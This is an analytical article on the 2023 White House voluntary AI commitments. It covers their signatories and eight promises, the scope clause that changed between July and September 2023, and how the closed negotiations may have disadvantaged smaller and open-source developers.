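# The 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments and the Exclusion of Smaller Developers

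## What were the 2023 White House AI commitments, and why were they made?

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) that sixteen companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. Seven companies made them on 21 July 2023, eight more on 12 September 2023, and Apple on 26 July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test new models before release, to guard them against theft and to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio. The promises have no legal force. Some critics called them too weak. Others objected that the White House had worked out the terms in private with a few leading firms, and that the deal would put startups and open-source developers at a disadvantage in the market.

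### The announcement and the signatories

Biden announced the first round of commitments in the Roosevelt Room with executives of the seven companies beside him. He called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks of AI would also take new laws, regulations and oversight (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

| Date | Signatories |
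|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 (first round) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 (second round) | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

The White House published the terms in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* on the day of the first announcement, under three headings. Under "safety", companies accept a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. "Security" covers protecting AI systems against hackers and disloyal insiders. "Trust" is the loosest heading and covers the labelling of AI-generated content, bias, privacy, child protection, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

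The first round consisted of four of the largest technology companies and three specialist AI developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Inflection, which also makes a chatbot. The second round was more mixed. Cohere builds language models and Stability AI builds image generators, but Nvidia designs the chips that AI runs on, Scale AI prepares training data, and Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce mostly sell software to businesses. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen companies on their promises and noted that some largely do not develop models.

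Apple was the last company to sign, ten months after the second round. The White House announced Apple's signature in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, told the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2024) that signing was a "natural outgrowth" of the AI products Apple had unveiled that June.

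### The policy setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By early February it had more than 100 million users, and no consumer application had ever grown faster. Google announced a competitor, Bard, within days. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, and Anthropic introduced Claude on the same day.

Congress had passed no general AI law when the White House sought the commitments. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service overview, counted at least 40 bills with AI provisions in the Congress then sitting, none of which had passed by June 2023. The previous Congress had considered at least 75 and enacted six. Federal AI laws up to then mostly funded research or told government agencies how to handle AI themselves. Harris also observed that AI systems often need so much data and other resources that few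 organisations beyond "a handful of technology companies" can develop them, so the field was already concentrated before the White House invited anyone to make a pledge. In June 2025, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) still recorded no federal law that gave the government broad powers over the development or use of AI.

By early 2023, the federal government had published advice on AI. In October 2022, the White House released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper on how automated systems should treat people. According to the legal disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document*, the Blueprint is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". On 26 January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards,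 released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations of any size can use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Congress had asked for the framework, and NIST spent 18 months on it and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

Lawyers call documents of this kind soft law, meaning norms that governments promote without legal force, such as pledges, codes and guidance. The July 2023 commitments are also soft law, but unlike the two earlier documents, they contain specific promises by named companies and focus on the most powerful systems.

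The administration presented the commitments as a stopgap. It was drafting an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) and said it would seek bipartisan legislation. The July document calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was already thinking about the next set. "It's a moving target," he said in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). He and other officials conceded that they would struggle to keep pace with the technology unless Congress passed stricter rules and funded regulators.

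The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, and expected to pass it by the end of the year. The administration had consulted twenty governments about the commitments before announcing them, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), AGORA's archived copy of the fact sheet from the day of the announcement. The administration hoped the commitments would contribute to an international code of conduct.

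Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The commitments were a stopgap, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked them.

### Frontier models, weights and red-teaming

Much of the text concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. In July 2023 that meant GPT-4 and its closest rivals. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered the explicit focus on these models one of the main new features of the announcement.

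A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, even without the developer's consent. The White House therefore described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system" in the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, and several of the commitments are about protecting them.

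Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People often loosely call these open-weight models open source. Small companies, universities and hobbyists depend heavily on them because adapting one costs far less than training a model from scratch. The first seven signatories disagreed about releasing weights. Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Ee and O'Brien found no guidance in the commitments on how a company should decide whether to release its weights, and were not surprised that the seven had reached no consensus.

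Red-teaming, the subject of the first commitment, means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail. For example, a tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, and report whatever works so the developer can fix the problem before release.

### Why a pledge and not a rule

The clearest reason for using voluntary commitments was speed. A statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and in 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. A federal agency can write binding regulations only where a statute already gives it the power, and normally only after publishing a draft and considering public comments. A pledge needs only the agreement of the companies that make it. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and critic of the commitments, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023)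 that the White House may have felt "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to look active.

There was also a legal argument for voluntary commitments. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, pointed to *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which a court struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about the political advertisements they carried. The court held that the law compelled speech and so violated the First Amendment. A law that forced AI companies to open their data and models to outsiders might also be struck down, or at least spend years in litigation, whereas a company that opens them by choice has no law to challenge. Nonnecke, who then directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, added that the commitments could help the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against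 companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The promised tests and reports would give it documents to use as evidence. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary standard and apply the same standard in several countries.

In exchange, the government gave up penalties, and the White House set up no system to track what the signatories did. Wang and colleagues write that a company that signs a voluntary measure can claim to follow it while doing nothing, follow only part of it, or follow it in ways that no outsider can check. The companies also did not accept any outside veto over a release. According to Bloomberg Government, they had to report risks such as bias or misuse but did not have to eliminate them. A New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White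 House*, called the agreed rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said experts thought the companies were already doing most of what they had promised.

The other loss was public rule-making, and for companies outside the deal it probably mattered most. When an agency proposes a regulation, even a three-person startup can object to the draft, and the agency has to respond to significant comments. The commitments had no such stage. Bloomberg Government described them as the product of "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". Soft law can include public comment. NIST's framework was also voluntary, but anyone could comment on the drafts, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still links to the feedback. But that process took a year and a half, while the White House announced the commitments about two months after Biden first met the heads of the leading AI companies.

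Less than a week before Nonnecke's defence of the commitments came out, Tech Brew quoted her as saying that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Both judgements can be right, because a pledge may be the best measure available to a president without a majority in Congress even if its signatories wrote it to suit themselves.

### Two complaints in one

The objection on behalf of smaller developers is that they had no say in the commitments and that the result favours the firms that did. Guest lists, drafts and participants' accounts can settle the first claim. The second is causal and needs evidence that the commitments raised rivals' costs, won customers for the signatories or shaped later law in their favour. Neither claim proves the other, because a private deal can produce terms that impose no costs on outsiders, and an open consultation can still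 lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

Reports from the time often confuse the two, as well as the commitments and the regulation that people expected to come next. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some experts and "upstart competitors" feared "the type of regulation being floated" would benefit OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies could not afford to comply. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had used the occasion to support a licensing regime for highly capable models, which would be a far heavier burden than a pledge that nobody outside the group had to sign.

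The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the commitments might indicate what regulation the industry would support, or might even forestall regulation. Its *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* added that they could "set the tone" for smaller AI companies that had not been part of the White House conversations. If they did, a startup could be affected by a document it had never signed. Much of the case against the commitments depends on whether that happened.

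Complaints about representation extended beyond the commitments and continued after the Biden administration. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that "no one representing innovation in startups" sat on a 23-member AI safety board at the Department of Homeland Security. In August 2026 the Trump administration and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of certain AI models before release, which the administration decided not to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported both parts of the earlier objection: only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room, and smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would drift towards "government-approved" closed models.

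The terms "small" and "excluded" need qualification, because the first round included startups and large companies were also left out at times. Three of the seven companies in that round were young: OpenAI dated from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and Inflection from 2022. O'Brien and Miller called Anthropic and Inflection startups, but the two had raised more than $1.7 billion over the preceding few months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023). The White House did not invite Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, to its meeting with AI executives in May 2023. An official told reporters that the meeting was "focused on companies currently leading in the space" (Fortune, 2023). IBM and Nvidia were missing from the July announcement.

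The officials seem to have picked companies for their perceived lead in AI, with little regard for age or headcount. The useful distinction is therefore between the leading firms and smaller developers, meaning companies or groups that build AI models without the leaders' money, computing power or market position. By this definition, a university laboratory that published an open-weight model was a smaller developer in July 2023, while Anthropic, though a young company, was not.

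## What exactly did the companies promise?

The terms fill about three pages. Each of the eight commitments has a one-sentence heading and a paragraph of detail, and several headings promise more than the paragraphs beneath them. Wang and colleagues found no "decidable criteria" for judging whether a company had kept a commitment. To grade the signatories, they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and decided for themselves what evidence would satisfy each one. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. The commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of their disagreements.

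A scope clause near the top of the text limits several commitments to new and unusually powerful models. The White House rewrote this clause between July and September 2023 but hardly changed the eight paragraphs. For smaller developers, the rewritten clause matters more than anything in those paragraphs.

### Safety: red-teaming and information sharing

The first commitment is to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, with help from independent experts. In the July text, the White House listed five areas that need "significant attention":

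- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes it easier to design or obtain a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, meaning help with finding or exploiting flaws in software, although the same skills can serve defence and may be worth keeping;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical equipment;
- the ability of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

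The companies also promised to advance research on AI safety, including work on how models reach their decisions, and to publish their red-teaming procedures.

The commitments include no common set of tests or benchmarks, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out. The White House also did not specify who would audit the technology, according to Fortune (2023). The preface and the fact sheet put testing before release, but the testing commitment itself sets no deadline.

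A worse gap is that a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still meet this commitment as written. Ee and O'Brien noted that the text does not require a company to brief senior staff on the findings before they decide on a release. It also does not require outsiders to test the finished model rather than an earlier version that further training may change. Wang and colleagues counted the commitment as met if a company showed internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and coverage of all the listed risks.

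In the second commitment, each company promises to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. This is narrower than the commitment's heading, which covers sharing information among companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The forum "can facilitate" exchanges about new capabilities and threats, but no company promises to share any information through it. The White House named only one existing standard, NIST's framework.

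Joining a forum is easy to verify. Wang and colleagues accepted membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body within NIST, as evidence of this, and assessed actual sharing separately. To assess sharing with government, they looked for information that was not already public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July announcement. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease fears that antitrust law would limit such cooperation between competitors. Companies also promised to work closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". That list does not include smaller AI developers, and the text does not entitle them to join a forum or see what its members share.

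### Security: model weights and bug bounties

The third commitment covers the weights of unreleased models within scope. A company will treat them as "core intellectual property", give access only to staff whose jobs require it, keep them in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak them. The protection must match what the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a firm with weak security everywhere could comply with weak security for its weights. Each company may still choose to publish its weights, since the commitment guards only against "unsanctioned release".

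The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its researchers' comments on the commitments in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023). Tim Fist observed that companies already had a strong financial reason to protect model weights, because a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars to train. He still wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met the commitments, especially on security, where measures may be much less effective in practice than on paper. His colleague Bill Drexel worried that newer laboratories might underestimate Chinese efforts to steal their models.

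The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by a model. Software companies have long run such schemes, known as bug bounties. A signatory can start a bounty, hold a contest, offer prizes or add its AI systems to a bounty programme it already runs. The last option makes this one of the easiest promises for an established technology company to keep, while a startup without a programme would have to set up a bounty, contest or prize.

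The text sets no minimum reward, no deadline for fixing a flaw, and no legal protection for people who look for flaws. Wang and colleagues cite research by Longpre and others, who argued that company policies discouraged outside testing because researchers feared legal reprisals.

### Trust: watermarks, reports, research and social problems

The fifth commitment covers AI-generated audio and visual content. The companies promised to develop watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content itself, or provenance data, which records where a file came from. Either should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. The companies also promised to build tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from their systems. The commitment exempts material that nobody would mistake for reality and outputs that are recognisable as AI-generated,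 such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

The watermarking commitment covers only AI systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and the text sets no deadline for developing one. A slow developer could therefore release several image generators before the commitment applied. WilmerHale also noted that the text sets no precise technical standard. The companies agreed only to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a framework.

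The watermarking commitment does not cover text, although the fact sheet spoke broadly of helping users know "when content is AI generated". Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time mainly produced text. He accepted that watermarks have limits, since they can be removed from text by paraphrasing and from images by further editing. Ee and O'Brien noted that propaganda campaigns based on AI-written text would remain a concern. They could not tell whether technical or political obstacles explained the omission.

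The sixth commitment is the easiest for an outsider to check. Companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, describing what the model can do, where it fails and which uses are suitable or unsuitable. The report should also cover safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing the company used to judge whether the model was fit for release. Wang and colleagues turned this list into seven indicators, more than for any other commitment. They also observed that companies agreed to make such information public only under this commitment.

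The preface to the July text describes companies publishing the results of their safety assessments and mentions no exceptions. Under the commitment itself, however, they publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as doing so is "responsible". An exception makes sense because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but the company decides what to hold back. WilmerHale noted that the text leaves unclear how detailed the reports must be.

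The seventh commitment is the vaguest. In its heading, the companies promise to "prioritize research" on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. In the paragraph, they commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks. Wang and colleagues found no definition in the text of satisfactory progress on privacy or child protection. They credited a company with empowering its trust and safety team if it identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. They gave Meta the point for child protection because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

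The last commitment is to support frontier AI systems that could help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats. Companies also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. The companies set no budget or target, so one that sells a model to hospitals could claim to be keeping this promise through its ordinary business.

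### Which promises depend on the scope clause

The five commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bug bounties, watermarking and public reports apply only to models or systems within scope. Developers promised almost nothing specific about models outside it. The commitments to join a forum, research societal risks and address social problems apply whatever a company releases, as do a few promises within the other five, such as those to advance safety research and to work on a common framework for identifying AI-generated media.

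Most of the specific duties therefore apply only to companies with a model in scope, and most of the duties that apply regardless are easy to meet. A company with no such model could meet its commitments by joining a forum, funding some research and running a training scheme.

The scope clause defines which *models* the commitments cover, but the paragraphs on bounties and watermarks refer to *systems* within scope. Presumably a system counts if it runs on a covered model. The text does not specify whether a company that builds a product on another company's model, as many AI startups do, takes on any of these duties.

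### What changed between July and September

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Jeff Zients hosted the companies of the second round at the White House, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The revised terms appeared as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. These are the differences:

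| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | Calls the commitments a first step towards binding obligations | No preface |
| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Roles | No mention | Responsibilities depend on an actor's role, and risk management depends on each system's capabilities |
| Scope | Models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" | Models more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model" |
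| Red-teaming | Five risk areas | The same five, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case"; reference to privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
| Information sharing | A forum can help companies share information | The same, in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
| Other six commitments | Original wording | No change |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No change |

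The qualifier on relevance is sensible, since a company has little reason to test whether a photo-editing model can help build a radiological weapon. But the company decides what is relevant, and red-teaming is partly meant to reveal abilities that the developers did not expect.

The reference to contracts could have a wider effect. Several second-round companies sell software to other businesses, and their agreements with customers may limit what they can show to outside testers or share in a forum. A company also helps write its own contracts, so it has some control over what the exception covers. In the red-teaming paragraph, the new words appear in a sentence about why red-teaming matters, so it is unclear whether they limit the promise itself.

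The sentence on roles reflects the very different lines of business of the companies in the second round, but it assigns no duties to any role. Even the companies that build few or no models promised to secure model weights, and Wang and colleagues later recommended writing separate commitments for each layer of the AI supply chain. The sentence also offers little to smaller developers, since a ten-person company that trains and releases its own model has the same role as Google.

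The new scope clause made the biggest difference. The July clause gave five examples of the models that a new model would have to outperform to be covered: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. Fist, at CNAS, pointed out that any model no more capable than GPT-4 fell outside the commitments. Specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth seemed to fall outside them too. Fist thought it would be nearly impossible to get commitments from everyone who could build such systems, because far more developers could do so.

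If the White House had kept that clause in September, it would probably have had little effect on most of the second-round companies, whose models were generally well behind GPT-4. The September wording instead measured each company against its own best model, so the commitments could apply to these companies too. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July wording, including the narrower scope clause, as the text of that company's promises.

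### A startup below the frontier

Suppose that a startup's best model scores 40 on some general test of ability and that GPT-4, the strongest model on the market, scores 80. The startup then releases a better model, which scores 55. (Neither text names a test or a unit for "overall more powerful", so the numbers are only an illustration.)

If the startup had signed the July text, none of the five model-specific commitments would apply to the new model, because 55 is below 80. Under the September text, all five would apply in full, because 55 is above the startup's own 40. The startup would need independent experts to help test the model for whichever of the five risks were relevant. It would also need a programme to detect insider threats to the model's weights, a reward scheme for people who found flaws and a public report. If the model produced realistic images or audio, the startup would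 have to add a watermark or provenance data.

The two clauses have the same effect for the company with the industry's best model. That company was OpenAI, so a new OpenAI model that surpassed its previous best would be in scope under either clause. The wording matters only for companies behind the leader, and the further behind a company is, the more of its releases are covered by one clause but not the other. Some of the first seven companies to sign were in this position. Under the July clause, Meta could have released a stronger successor to Llama 2 without any model-specific duty, as long as the successor did not surpass GPT-4.

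The September clause can also treat a weaker model more strictly than a stronger one. If a large signatory whose best model scored 80 released a cheaper one that scored 70, the cheaper model would be out of scope, while the startup's model, which scored 55, would be in scope. This is odd in terms of risk, because the model that scored 70 is presumably more dangerous. The clause is easier to defend as a way to make each company look carefully at whatever is new to it.

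All of this supposes that the startup signed. A startup that had not signed would owe nothing under either text.

### What does "current" mean?

The July clause covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", but it is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or the day a company releases a new model. This is another problem with the clause, and it became more important as models improved.

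The list of named models supports reading the threshold as fixed in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of generative models, and Fist compared future releases with "today's best" system. On this reading, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level permanently, and a growing number of developers can exceed it.

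How quickly that happens depends partly on cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, measured the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. It found that this price had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) put the average fall at about 47% a quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given level of performance drops fastest just after a model first reaches it, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch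 up.

These figures show that strong models have become cheap to run, but a developer who wants to surpass GPT-4 has to train a model, which a small company may still be unable to afford. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The high end matches the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That analysis considers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and combines their trends using subjective weights.

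The range is so wide that compounding it gives very different results. Suppose the computing for a frontier model cost $30 million in July 2023, in line with Fist's "tens of millions", and that this cost falls in proportion to the computing power required. After three years, the same capability would cost about $1.1 million at the low rate and less than $140 at the high rate. The second figure is not believable, which is a reason not to project the high rate over several years. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. Still, even the low rate would mean that many startups could afford to train a model at GPT-4's level by 2026.

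Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that the best downloadable models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag held, models as capable as GPT-4 was in July 2023 were running on home computers well before 2026. A clause written for a handful of the world's most advanced systems would then cover fairly ordinary releases from developers that had signed.

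Alternatively, the frontier may move as more powerful models are released. "Industry frontier" normally means the best that exists at the time, and the White House introduced its list of models with "e.g.", so they may be only examples. On this reading, a new model is in scope only if it is more powerful than every model already released. A company whose model matched the leader, or came a close second, would have promised nothing specific about it. Very few releases would qualify in any year. Hardly any of those would come from smaller developers, and most of the leading firms' releases would be exempt too.

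"Current" also appears in the September clause, where its effect is milder. If it refers to the company's best model in September 2023, nearly everything the company releases a few years later will be in scope, including its small, cheap models. If it refers to the company's best model at the time of each release, only models that beat that one are in scope. On either reading, a developer that keeps improving its best model will repeatedly come into scope, however far it is behind the industry.

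Wang and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, though they acknowledged that other models might also fall within scope. Their choice makes the companies easier to compare but does not settle which releases the July signatories' promises covered.

### How long the commitments last

Both versions include the same sentence on duration, in which the companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until rules "covering substantially the same issues" are in force. Neither version has an expiry date, a review or a procedure for withdrawing. "Intend" is weaker than "commit", which is used throughout the eight paragraphs, so a company that changed its mind could argue that it had only described its plans.

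The condition for ending the commitments is just as open to interpretation. The regulations must have come into force, so a bill that has passed but not yet taken effect would not meet it. The text does not specify whether the regulations must be federal or whether those of a single state or the European Union would count. It also does not say what happens if a law covers only some of the same issues. A law on watermarking might end the watermarking commitment alone, or leave all eight in place because most of the issues remained unregulated. No official or court is responsible for deciding, so in practice each company judges for itself.

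The clause makes the meaning of "current" more important because the commitments can last for as long as Congress fails to act. Over a few months, a fixed frontier and a moving one would have covered much the same models, but the difference grows with each year of delay.

The duration clause also ties the commitments to the dispute over smaller developers. The White House wrote that the commitments were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and under the clause they last until regulation on much the same subjects replaces them. That regulation would also bind companies that never signed the commitments.

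## How were the commitments negotiated, and who was left out?

The White House first met with the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May 2023 and announced the commitments eleven weeks later, on 21 July. It published a guest list for the meeting and the final text of the commitments, but neither it nor the companies released any drafts. The evidence about the negotiations therefore consists mostly of officials' later recollections and a few hints in the public documents.

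### The talks, month by month

Officials were talking to AI companies before the May meeting. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss the security risks of AI tools. She urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Watermarking was one of the eight commitments announced three months later.

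Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote the invitation to the May meeting. Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* quotes its proposal for "a frank discussion of the risks" and of ways to reduce them. The evening before the meeting, officials briefed reporters by telephone. In the White House's transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), one official described the guests as four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". Reporters could not attend the meeting.

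Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting. The White House listed nine other officials as attending, including Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed, Prabhakar, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Biden also dropped in. The only people listed from outside the government were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google.

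The official summary lists three main subjects discussed at the meeting: how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate those systems, and how to protect them from attackers. The July document's headings of trust, safety and security cover much the same subjects. Officials may have raised them, since NIST's framework covers similar ones. Either way, four companies were discussing the outline of the commitments with the government eleven weeks before anyone else saw the text.

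Ben Buchanan, whom the administration named as special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave one of the fullest first-hand accounts of the negotiation in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said that Biden and Harris had brought in the chief executives "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". Officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies "came back in July". He said little more about the negotiation. The official summary from May does not mention a planned pledge, only that the chief executives would keep engaging with the administration. Officials may have kept the plan private, or Buchanan may have remembered the meeting as more purposeful than it was.

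The companies asked for at least one further meeting, a session on cybersecurity threats and best practices that the White House hosted some time after 4 May. Neuberger also said that the government had briefed leading AI laboratories on cybersecurity, as Ee and O'Brien noted. These sessions may have influenced the commitment to protect model weights, although no participant has described a connection.

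In June, Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco. He also asked Barack Obama for help. Obama then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* (2023). In ABC News's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), an aide said that Obama had met AI industry leaders and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. Both articles appeared days after Biden signed the executive order, drew on aides to the two presidents and were mainly about the order, so they are weak evidence that Obama changed anything in the commitments.

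On 20 July, the day before the announcement, officials briefed reporters again but would not confirm whether more companies were about to join. Eight joined on 12 September. The White House gave even less explanation when Apple signed in July 2024, mentioning it in the second paragraph of a fact sheet about progress on the executive order.

### Who ran the talks, and who wrote the terms?

The published accounts do not name a chief negotiator. Prabhakar sent the invitation and Harris led the May meeting, but the work was probably centred in the chief of staff's office. Zients, the chief of staff, explained the commitments to the press. Reed was his deputy, and Buchanan also worked there. At a think-tank event published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said that the government moves "much faster" when that office cares about something. According to the Washington Examiner,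 Zients recalled Biden telling his staff to move faster than the "normal government pace".

Accounts differ on whether the government or the companies led the process. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called it a "White House-led process" in a statement that FedScoop published. Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe* described the July pledge as "an industry-led effort". The newspaper's list of the companies involved leaves out Meta, so its description may not be very careful. Clegg had taken part, but he had a reason to present the promises as the government's idea.

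The origins of some of the terms count against the theory that the companies wrote the document alone. Neuberger raised watermarking with the companies in April. Red-teaming was established practice in cybersecurity, and an official on the May press call said the government was working to adapt it to language models. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of public reports on new models, although Google researchers had helped devise such reports years earlier.

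The companies' influence is easier to see in what the text does not demand. Emily Bender told Tech Brew that the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. One official insisted to reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing, but did not identify which. The most plausible reading is that officials chose most of the subjects and the companies limited how much the text would require of them, but only the drafts could confirm this.

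Each side had some power over the other. The administration could not order the companies to do most of what it wanted. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration had no authority to require watermarking, so a company could have refused. But the companies knew that an executive order was coming and did not know what it would contain. The order, which Biden signed in October, used the Defense Production Act, a law written for wartime, to make companies hand over detailed safety-test results. Signing the commitments in July was an easy way to show that stricter rules were unnecessary, or to influence those rules.

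Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, went further in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*. They thought it "likely fair to assume" that the White House had offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that might refuse. Their evidence was that the executives had travelled to Washington when they could have signed online. This proves very little, because executives also travel to Washington for publicity.

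The officials themselves also came under suspicion. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused large AI companies of using outside experts on loan to the government to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". Buchanan had come to the White House on such a loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The centre got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

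The documents concern hiring before the 2023 talks, and the article does not discuss the commitments, so it gives no reason to think that Buchanan wrote any term to suit Anthropic. It does show that Buchanan, who later worked with the companies on the text, came from a small professional circle that included some of their investors. Startup founders and open-source volunteers had fewer such connections.

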